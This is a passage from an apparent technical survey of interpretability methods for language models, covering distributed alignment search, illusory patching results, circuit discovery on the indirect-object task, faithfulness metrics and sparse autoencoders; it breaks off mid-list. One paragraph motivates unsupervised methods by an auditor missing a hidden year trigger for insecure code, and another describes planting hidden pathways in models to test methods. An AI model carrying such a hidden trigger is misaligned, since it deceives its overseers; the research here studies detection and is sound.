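Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may represent it non-linearly. Two versions of their paper report different DAS results for the smaller Gemma-2. One reports an average of 56% and 69% at the best layer, while the other reports 31% and 35%, the figures that Arad and colleagues repeat.

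The shared-task entries raised the averages for cities by 9 to 12 points and those for multiple choice by 1 to 4, but did not improve the average for the carry. Arad and colleagues warn against reading too much into the gains, because a non-linear map is so flexible that it may find variables that aren't in the model, much as a large probe can memorise its labels. They want more controls to show that the variable is in the model and was not introduced by the map. This seems less of a concern for these two entries than for others, since the more flexible one used its extra layers only during training, and the simpler one did about as well.

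### Maps that fit any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that a complex enough map can match even an untrained network to any algorithm. In the carry example, suppose researchers may use any reversible function to split an activation into "carry" and "everything else". Replacing the carry from 17 + 25 with the 0 from 13 + 24 should change the answer from 42 to 32. The function can translate this new combination into an activation right next to the one for 15 + 17, from which the network writes 32. A flexible enough function can do the same for every pair of sums, provided that the network distinguishes the inputs and can produce the outputs. The swap then gives the predicted answer because the function has done the addition, even if the network computes no carry.

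Sutter and colleagues found that sufficiently complex maps aligned almost perfectly with all the models they tested, including models that could not do the task. Non-linear maps with only one or two layers also reached perfect alignment as the models trained. Linear maps came close only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance. High accuracy with a non-linear map therefore doesn't even show that the model can do the task.

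The obvious response is to allow only linear maps, as DAS does. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody has found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such representations. This is only partly reassuring, because researchers who search with linear maps are unlikely to find non-linear representations, and the carry may have one.

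Sutter and colleagues suggest giving more weight to whether a map generalises beyond its training data. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* checks this by training a DAS direction on all but one of several grammatical constructions and testing it on the one left out. A map that has only memorised its training pairs should fail this test. Researchers can also use a control from probing, which is to check whether the same kind of map fits an untrained copy of the network just as well.

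*Parasite Features* (2026) shows, in theory and by experiment, that linear maps can also mislead, by linking causally unrelated features that together imitate the hypothesised variable. In one case, the map makes the subject's gender control whether the verb is singular or plural. Plain rotations, which DAS uses, failed on tasks that needed a more expressive map, but adding another linear step made spurious links more likely. The paper still recommends more expressive maps when simple ones fail, as long as researchers check whether the pathway they find is real.

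### Pathways that open only during the experiment

Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 how a linear swap can give the right answer by the wrong route. A model with three numbers in its activation is enough to see the problem. The first number, p, is the subject's number, which the later layers ignore. The second, q, is 0 for every normal sentence, although the later layers would respond to it if it changed. The third, r, is also the subject's number, and it is the one the model uses:

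logit("are") − logit("is") = 0 × p + 2 × q + 1 × r

A plural subject gives (+1, 0, +1) and a difference of +1. A singular subject gives (−1, 0, −1) and a difference of −1. DAS could learn the third direction, which would be correct, or the direction halfway between the first two, (0.71, 0.71, 0). Replacing the plural sentence's value along this halfway direction with the singular sentence's value subtracts 1 from both p and q and gives (0, −1, +1). The difference is now −2 + 1 = −1, as the hypothesis predicts, even though r still has its plural value. The swap took the subject's number from p but changed the verb through q, which is normally dormant.

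Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that even explanations anyone would accept can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. If a model spreads information about whether the subject is singular or plural over many entries, the next layer probably doesn't use some of them, so a good direction can include unused entries. Wu and colleagues also argued that the illusions found in real models came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

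*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that swaps often push activations outside their normal range, as the one above does with q. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but taking the first entry from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. Both entries come from real inputs, but no real input produces them together. The usual argument for patching, that it only uses values the model would really have, therefore applies to each part separately but not to the combination.

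Grant and colleagues also measured the problem for three common methods, including DAS, and found that all three produced activations further from the normal ones than chance variation would explain. The difference can be harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate a part of the network that is inactive on every normal input. In a small network they constructed, adding the average difference between two classes to one activation changed the decision only because it activated such a part. In a different context, the same edit unexpectedly produced a third class. Whether these abnormal activations matter depends on the claim being tested. For example, an experimenter might deliberately change a direction to show that the model doesn't use it.

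As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues added a term to the DAS training loss that pulls each swapped activation towards the average of normal activations with the same values of the variables. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the divergence from normal activations without loss of accuracy, as long as the term had a small weight. In artificial tasks, directions trained this way also worked better on classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues say that staying close to normal activations lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out.

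Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by building hidden pathways into four language models. The pathways did nothing on any of the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off showed which swaps had depended on them. In one task, the models chose between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", and in the other they chose between "he" and "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that". The table shows how many of DAS's successful swaps got more than half their effect from the planted pathways when DAS trained on the altered models. The ranges cover three types of pathway that drive individual neurons outside their normal range.

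| Model | "he" or "she" | "is" or "are" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90–95% | 0–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

DAS mostly did not use the planted pathways for verbs in GPT-2, where the model's own signal is strong, but it found them nearly everywhere else. In another test, DAS could not use the directions known to carry gender, yet on GPT-2 it still succeeded on 12% to 26% of examples, always mainly through the planted pathways. DAS can therefore score well while giving a completely wrong account of the model's mechanism.

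Measuring how far a swapped activation lies from normal ones did not help identify swaps that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. On the gender task, two common distance measures identified these swaps with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing. The misleading swaps tended to lie closer to normal activations than the genuine swaps did, possibly because a planted pathway lets a small change alter the model's decision.

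Liu and Chen had more success by examining what happens after the swap. Their test reruns the model with every later neuron held within the range it has in normal runs with the same output, and measures how much of the decision disappears. It identified the wrong-mechanism successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 for the three types of pathway in the table. It did much worse, at 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models, when each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was abnormal. They also penalised DAS during training for causing unusual activity in later layers. On GPT-2's gender task, this reduced the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%. The penalty didn't solve the problem when DAS was prevented from using the genuine directions.

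Makelov and Wu disagreed about how common natural pathways are. Planted pathways can't show this, so Liu and Chen also applied their test to the unaltered models. At most 0.8% of successful swaps made with standard methods, including DAS, depended on neurons outside their normal range. Even when they excluded the direction DAS had learned and the one along which activations varied most, 2,232 swaps succeeded in Pythia-6.9B and none looked suspicious. These results favour Wu and colleagues, since the genuine signal apparently extends beyond the excluded directions.

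In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of DAS's 154 successes on verbs depended on abnormal activity when DAS had to avoid the same two directions. Liu and Chen call these only candidates, because nobody knows the true mechanism and later layers can compensate when the test restricts earlier ones. The test also missed nearly all the cases in the altered models where only the combination of neurons was abnormal, catching at most 2.6% of them. If natural pathways are of this kind, the test would give the same reassuring results for GPT-2 and Pythia.

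### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Many researchers expected patching to show where to change a model. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used it to find where GPT models retrieve facts, such as the city a landmark is in. They added noise to the landmark's name, restored one activation at a time, and found large effects in the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the name. They then changed the fact the model retrieved by editing the weights of one of these MLPs.

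Hase and colleagues tested this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) by comparing, for each fact, the patching effect at a layer with the success of an edit there. Edits often worked in layers where patching had not located the fact, and the patching effect was almost no help in predicting whether an edit would succeed. The researchers also tried several other kinds of edit, including erasing and amplifying facts. For one of these, patching helped predict success, but knowing which layer had been edited was a far better predictor.

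The usual reply is that patching and editing test different things. Patching identifies which activation carries the fact during a run, while an edit changes weights that the model uses in every run. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit can make an MLP in layer 3 add a vector that layer 10 uses, even if layer 3 had nothing to do with the fact before. A successful edit in layer 3 therefore doesn't refute a patching result that locates the fact in layer 6.

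This defends using patching to explain a model, but leaves much less reason to use it as a guide to changing one. It also weakens one of the tests that Orgad and colleagues want to apply to interpretability research. If edits succeed in many places, a successful edit at the predicted place is poor evidence for the prediction unless the researcher also reports how well the same edit works elsewhere.

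## Finding which components carry out a task

Patching measures how much one head or one direction matters, but most tasks need several components that pass information to one another. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as what carries out a task. The search for one usually has five steps:

1. Draw the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs. Every part reads the sum of what the earlier parts have added to the residual stream, so an edge runs from each node to every later one. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges if a head's queries, keys and values count as separate destinations.
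2. Score each edge by how much the output changes when that edge alone carries its activation from a corrupted input, such as "The key to the cabinet" for "The keys to the cabinet".
3. Keep the edges with the highest scores.
4. Run the model on the clean input again, with corrupted activations on all the other edges.
5. Compare the result with the full model's.

Patching an edge is more precise than patching a node, because only one later component receives the changed value. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, write the input to a node v in step 4 as a sum over all edges e that run from an earlier node u to v:

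input to v = Σ [ i_e × z_u + (1 − i_e) × z′_u ]

Here z_u is the output of u in the current run, z′_u is its output on the corrupted input, and i_e is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. The computation is an ordinary run on the clean input when the circuit contains every edge, and a run on the corrupted input when it contains none.

### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the best-known circuit by hand in GPT-2 Small. The task is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

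A simple algorithm solves the task. It finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that together roughly carry out this algorithm.

| Heads | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | second "John" | attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Previous token heads | "went" | copy information about "John" to the word after it |
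| Induction heads | second "John" | use that copy to find "went", and send the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | last word | collect the signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | last word | attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | last word | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | last word | copy the name if the regular name movers are missing |

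They worked backwards from the output. First they replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence with three unrelated names. Replacing the contributions of three heads in the last layers (the name movers) greatly reduced the logit difference, and replacing those of two others (the negative name movers) greatly increased it. They then looked for heads that influence the name movers' queries, found the four S-inhibition heads, and traced those heads' inputs in the same way.

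They also tested the roles separately. If a name mover copies names, passing a name's vector through its weights should raise that name's logit. Doing this put the name among the five most likely tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads mainly passed on the position of the first "John", and to a lesser extent the name itself.

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output over sentences that each contained three different names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, or 87% of its original value. They left all the MLPs in place, and GPT-2 could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

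If the account is right that the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. When the text mentioned Mary a second time ("Mary had a good day"), the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the text mentioned John again instead, the rate was 0.4%. This is better evidence than the 87%, because a wrong account could easily have failed the test. However, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

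### Estimating the effect of every edge at once

Patching every edge of GPT-2 Small takes more than 32,000 runs per pair of sentences, and larger models have more edges and slower runs. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that gives the slope (gradient) of the output with respect to every activation. For an edge from u to v and an output measure m:

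estimated change in m = (z′_u − z_u) · (gradient of m with respect to the input of v)

This treats the rest of the network as linear. The estimate is exact if the output changes in proportion to the change in the activation, and can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose an edge carries a single number z, which is 5 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one, and m equals z up to 2.5 and then stays at 2.5. Patching the edge lowers m from 2.5 to 0, but the slope of m at z = 5 is zero, so attribution patching gives the edge a score of zero.

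In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found that the estimates agreed poorly with real patching on a small model (R² = 0.27) and were on average too large by a factor of about two. Even so, the edges selected using these estimates matched hand-found circuits better than those selected by ACDC on two of three tasks. ACDC is an older method that patches edges in turn and deletes the ones with little effect. A rough estimate can be good enough to separate important edges from unimportant ones, though the comparison assumes that the hand-found circuits are right, which Syed and colleagues doubt.

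Integrated gradients, a 2017 technique for scoring input words, deals with flat slopes by averaging the slope at several points between the corrupted and the clean value. In the example, five equal steps give z = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The slope is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.4. Multiplying this by the change of −5 gives −2, close to the true −2.5. One version of the method takes these steps along the activations, layer by layer. Hanna and colleagues instead blend the two sentences' input vectors, so the same five steps can be used for all edges.

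One study compared plain attribution patching with a version that uses integrated gradients on six tasks in GPT-2 Small, including agreement in phrases like "The keys on the cabinet". On the agreement task, plain attribution patching found no useful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges. It scored the edge from the input to the first MLP too low, although the circuit needs that edge, and many of the heads it chose had no incoming edges and so received no clean information. The version with integrated gradients avoided both problems.

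Integrated gradients brought no such improvement on the indirect-object task. Circuits from both kinds of estimate levelled off at about 60% of the full model's performance, while circuits from real patching soon passed 80%. Where integrated gradients did help, overall accuracy doesn't fully explain why. Its errors weren't consistently smaller than the plain method's, and its ranking of all edges was further from that of real patching. It agreed better with real patching only on the top 50 or so edges, which seem to be the ones that matter.

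Hanna and colleagues also warn against judging a circuit by its overlap with another one. Their circuit for naming categories ("diamonds, and other" calls for "gems") shared a moderate number of nodes with their circuit for matching capitals to countries. The category circuit recovered 61% of performance on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit recovered only 20% on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this difference.

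Researchers are still working on the approximation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for the curvature of the output as well as its slope.

### Putting a number on circuit faithfulness

The usual score for a circuit C is the share of the full model's logit difference that it recovers. With N for the full network, ∅ for the empty circuit (everything ablated) and m for the average logit difference:

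f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

If m(N) = 4, m(∅) = 0 and m(C) = 3.4, then f = 3.4 / 4 = 0.85. The subtraction matters when the corrupted input favours the other answer. In the earlier example, where the clean run scored +3 and the corrupted run −2, a circuit with a logit difference of 2.25 would have f = (2.25 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.85. This is the formula for the normalised effect of a patch, applied to a whole set of edges.

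One number for one circuit isn't enough to compare methods, because a larger circuit will usually score better. The benchmark *MIB* therefore takes circuits of ten sizes from each method, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plots f against size k. It then computes two areas:

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best.

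CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit can outperform the model it comes from. Suppose that some components add 6 to the logit difference and others, like the negative name movers, subtract 2, so the full model reaches 4. For simplicity, assume that the effects add up and that the empty circuit scores 0.

| Circuit | Logit difference | f | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All helpful and harmful components | 4 | 1 | 0 |
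| Helpful components only | 6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Half of the helpful components | 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Half of the helpful and all harmful components | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The first two rows show why the measures favour different circuits. A circuit that leaves out the harmful components gets a higher CPR but a worse CMD, because it can explain what makes the model succeed but not everything the model does.

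The last two rows illustrate an objection in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025). A method that correctly identifies a harmful component as important will include it early, when the circuit has few helpful components to offset it. The small circuit then performs worse, so CMD gets worse even though the component belongs to the mechanism. The objection is sound, so CMD only partly measures what its designers wanted.

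A second weakness is that CMD gives little weight to the small circuits researchers mostly want, those with 1% or 2% of the edges. Because the area is taken over k, circuits with more than a tenth of the edges carry nine-tenths of the weight in the score. If a method's circuits recovered only 60% of the logit difference at every size up to 5% of the edges, and all of it from 10% on, its CMD would be 0.03, which looks nearly perfect.

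### The circuit track of the 2025 shared task

Three teams submitted a total of eight methods to the circuit track of the BlackboxNLP shared task. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods. Their parallel ensemble averages the scores from plain attribution patching and two versions that use integrated gradients. Their sequential ensemble uses such scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns which edges to keep. Their hybrid averages the sequential ensemble's scores with the other three sets.

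Nikankin and colleagues changed how edges are chosen after scoring. They dropped edges whose scores changed sign between resamples of the data, reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores, and replaced the usual step-by-step selection with an optimisation over the whole circuit. In another paper titled *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) scored complete paths from input to output.

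The table gives results for the indirect-object task as Arad and colleagues report them.

| Method | GPT-2 Small, CMD | GPT-2 Small, CPR | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CMD | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | not given | 0.72 | not given |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| With integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| Parallel ensemble | 0.02 | 2.11 | 0.02 | 1.88 |
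| Sequential ensemble | 0.03 | 2.37 | 0.02 | 1.71 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 1.88 |
| Better edge selection | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 1.71 |
| Path scoring | 0.02 | 2.24 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

On GPT-2, all these methods beat random circuits on CMD, but their scores are close together, and even plain attribution patching gets 0.03. Their CPR scores differ more, with the hybrid ensemble best at 2.43. Path scoring was among the best methods on GPT-2 but close to random on Qwen, so a ranking from one model may not hold for another.

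The results are also incomplete. The benchmark has 11 combinations of model and task, but the ensembles have scores for only three, and neither Mondorf's nor Brunello's team submitted anything for Llama-3.1 8B, the largest model. Nikankin's team covered nine. Their method did well on most, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching. Arad and colleagues note that some results may be missing only because a team lacked computing time before the deadline. They did not measure how long the methods take. They conclude that no method is clearly best, because the ranking depends on the measure.

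Real patching was not the best method either, although the others approximate it. On the indirect-object task in Qwen, *MIB* reports a CMD of 0.49 for it. The benchmark also includes a small model trained to contain a known circuit, where real patching ranked the true edges above the others less often than random scores did (AUROC of 0.28 against 0.44). One reason may be that real patching takes so much compute that the experimenters had to use fewer examples. Another is that it tests edges one at a time, so it misses an edge that has a backup.

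Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than ten billion parameters. In Llama-3.1 8B, the best baselines reach a CMD of 0.01 or less on indirect objects and arithmetic, but no better than 0.18 on the harder set of school science questions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also uses Llama 3.1, with single neurons as nodes, and tests a replacement for integrated gradients on the same benchmark. Wang and colleagues did a preliminary study of GPT-2 Medium, the next size up from their model, and found that some heads that directly affected the output did not attend to either name.

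### The score depends on the ablation

The 87% score that Wang and colleagues reported depends on both the circuit and how they tested it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the circuit and varied the test. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score, with a median well over 100% at the token positions that the circuit specifies. The score fell when they used activations from one other sentence rather than an average over many, and when they ablated at every position. Some combinations gave scores below zero, which means that the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one.

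A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before computing a percentage or compute a percentage for each prompt and then average. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 4.5 / 5 = 90%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 150%, which average to 112.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives their circuit a much higher score. The percentages for individual prompts also vary widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but fail to match it on many individual prompts.

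Part of this comes from a difference in the question, not an error. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer built by hand to compute what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the edge looks unnecessary. Replacing it with zeros destroys the positions, and the model fails. Whether the edge belongs to the circuit depends on whether keeping track of positions counts as part of the task. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the search and for the reference circuit, all three search methods they tried recovered that circuit perfectly.

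The indirect-object circuit has the same ambiguity. Averages over other sentences with names still carry the information that a name should come next, so the circuit explains which name GPT-2 picks but not why it writes a name at all. The second question matters because GPT-2 nearly always ranks the right name above the wrong one, but when it can write any word, it gives the right name 92% of the time in *MIB* and 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

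Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier circuit studies, which all used different procedures. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows the ablation method, and scores from different papers are rarely comparable.

### Other components compensate

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads had started to do the copying. Before the removal, four of these eight had behaved much like name movers, and the other four had done something else. Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout during training helped the model work with parts missing.

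Later work found the same compensation on ordinary text. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one layer of attention heads is removed, a later layer appears to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect for single heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens. If a head directly adds 1 to the right token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.4, later components have made up the other 0.6. Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, though it was seldom complete.

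Compensation can make an important head look unimportant, as with the two heads A and B that can each produce the plural verb alone. It also makes faithfulness a weak test of whether a circuit is complete, because a circuit with only A gets a perfect score even though it omits half of the mechanism.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter test. They removed the same set of heads K from the circuit and from the full model, and compared what was left:

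incompleteness = | m(C without K) − m(N without K) |

Removing K = {A} makes the circuit fail while the full model still writes "are", which shows that the circuit is missing a head. The 26-head circuit passed this test when random sets or whole classes of heads were removed. But a search for the worst set found a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the full model, or 87% of the original logit difference. Evidently, components outside the circuit can perform much of the same function. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the 26-head circuit, and only the completeness test showed that it was worse.

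### More than one circuit fits

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation meets the standard criteria, even when nothing has to be estimated. They trained networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true.

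There is more than one way to compute XOR from simpler steps:

(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions and found that both matched the same network perfectly. Each algorithm could also be mapped to several different places in the network. When they instead started by looking for circuits, they found many subsets of the network that reproduced its output without error, and the neurons in each subset could be interpreted in several consistent ways.

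Networks this small may exaggerate the problem. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail, whereas a language model has to handle an unlimited number of sentences. But a language model also has far more subsets of components to choose from.

Several circuits can each be enough to produce a behaviour, but two circuits that use different algorithms can't both be how the model produces it. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether researchers should demand a unique explanation or accept any that predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. Hanna and colleagues expect few circuits to be both faithful and complete, which would narrow the choice. This is hard to test on a real model because there are so many subsets of components to check.

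## Finding features without labels and describing them in words

Probes, erasure and interchange interventions start from a property that a researcher has already named, such as the subject's number. The search for circuits doesn't, but its nodes are whole attention heads and MLPs, each of which may handle many unrelated properties. These methods therefore do little to reveal what else a model keeps track of. An auditor who never thought of the year as a trigger for insecure code would not have trained a probe for it. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) mention this as a reason people expect unsupervised methods, which need no labels, to be useful for safety.

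A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so studying neurons one at a time is an unreliable way to find features. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents properties as directions that are not all at right angles. A vector with two entries has room for only two directions at right angles, but for any number at smaller angles. A model can therefore represent more properties than its activations have entries, as long as few of them are present at once.

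### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover these directions. Researchers train it on activations from a language model whose own weights stay fixed, and it learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large set. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, give the standard form, with x for the activation, h for the strengths of the features and x̂ for the reconstruction:

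h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ h_i

The first line is the encoder, in which ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second is the decoder, and each column of W_D is the direction of one feature. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets the balance between the error and the penalty. All columns of W_D have length 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by shrinking h and lengthening the columns.

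Suppose x = (3, 4) and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder's rows are (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and all biases are zero. The encoder computes −1, −2 and 5, which ReLU turns into h = (0, 0, 5). The table compares this h with two others, for λ = 0.1.

| h | x̂ | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
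| (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 4.95) | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

The first two answers reconstruct x perfectly, but the second uses only one feature and has the lower loss. The third has a slightly lower loss still, because the penalty rewards making every feature a little too weak. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features.

The loss has no term for the language model's output or for concepts that a person would recognise. Researchers hope that the description of the activations with the lowest loss will also be the one the model uses, but this isn't guaranteed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in a test where the true features were known, SAEs captured 71% of the variation in activations but recovered only 9% of those features.

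### Linking features into a graph

An SAE describes the activation at one place in the network. It doesn't show how the features in one layer produce those in the next, because an MLP with its own nonlinear steps lies between them. A transcoder has the same design as an SAE but a different target. It reads the input of an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output:

loss = |MLP(x) − ŷ|² + λ Σ h_i

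Each transcoder feature has a direction it reads, which is a row of W_E, and a direction it writes, which is a column of W_D. To trace one prediction, researchers replace the MLPs with transcoders and hold the attention weights and the normalisation at their values from the original run. The path from one feature to the next is then linear. For two features at the same position:

contribution of feature i to feature j = h_i × (direction i writes · direction j reads)

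An attribution graph shows these contributions as edges that run from the input tokens through the features to the logits. Researchers usually remove the weak edges. Ameisen and colleagues used such graphs in 2025 to trace circuits in large language models, including circuits behind some of the models' reasoning.

Transcoders never reproduce the MLPs exactly, so the graph also needs an error node for the difference between each MLP's output and its transcoder's. Suppose a feature for plural nouns has strength 3 and writes (1, 0), and a later feature for plural subjects reads (2, 1). The dot product of these vectors is 2, so the first feature contributes 3 × 2 = 6 to the second. If the transcoder's error at that point is (0, 2), it contributes another 2, so the graph explains three-quarters of the second feature's total input of 8.

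The rest comes from a node with no incoming edges, because nobody knows which features make it up. If the model passed the subject's number through that remainder, the graph would omit the step and still look complete. The graph also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it can show that information moved from "keys" to the verb's position but not why a head attended to "keys".

Smith and colleagues found that the part of a model's activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct contains useful information. They trained probes to detect harmful requests from either the original activations or an SAE's reconstructions. Using the reconstructions lowered AUROC by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the missing information evidently mattered most when the prompts changed.

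An attribution graph is computed on a substitute model, so it is a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers change a feature in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### Writing a label and scoring it

SAEs often have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to describe by hand. Researchers usually leave the job to a language model:

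1. They run the model under study on a large body of text and collect passages on which the feature is active.
2. A language model reads these passages and writes a label, for example "plural nouns".
3. A language model then receives the label and new passages, and predicts where the feature is active.
4. The score measures how well the predictions match the feature's real activity.

Step 3 has several versions. In "detection", the judge picks out the passages in which the feature is active. In "fuzzing", some words in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether those words activated the feature. In "simulation", the judge estimates how strong the feature is on each word, which takes more computation.

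Smith and colleagues use an extreme case to show that an SAE's average score can mislead. Suppose 9,000 of an SAE's 10,000 features each respond to one rare pair of words, and the other 1,000 do nearly all the reconstruction in a way nobody can interpret (the numbers are invented). Nine-tenths of the features would get excellent labels, but most of what the SAE does would remain unexplained. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting an average that gives more weight to frequently active features.

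A more basic limit is that the procedure never changes an activation, so the score reflects when a feature is active but not how it affects the output. In the toy model of agreement, "the nearest noun is plural" would be a perfect label for h2, even though changing h2 would not affect the verb.

A label can also misdescribe its feature. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that picked out Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature, labelled as mentions of living rooms, scored 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on their French translations. It did not respond to the French phrase at all, so it detected the English words "living room" and not mentions of living rooms in general.

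### Do well-labelled features steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues measured both sides of this on 90 SAEs, which covered three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE they computed an average label score and then steered the language model with 100 of its features. Steering adds a feature's direction v to the activation:

x′ = x + α m v

Here m is a typical size for the feature, such as its largest observed strength, and α is a factor the experimenter chooses. A language model gave the resulting text three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a feature that turned the text into gibberish scored badly even if the concept appeared in it.

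The rank correlation between label scores and steering scores was 0.298, so the SAE with the better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Part of this weak correlation may come from the experiment's design, because a wrong label will lower both scores if the judge compares the text with the feature's label.

They then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its likeliest next tokens. Steering scores were on average 52.5% higher than with the best earlier selection method, and their correlation with label scores fell to about zero. A researcher who wants features that affect the output should therefore measure that effect rather than rely on the label score. These results are averages for whole SAEs, so a label could still be useful for a particular feature.

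### Features from networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked what the scores look like when there is nothing learned to find. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

- the trained model
- the same model with all weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
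- the same, but with the trained token vectors left in place
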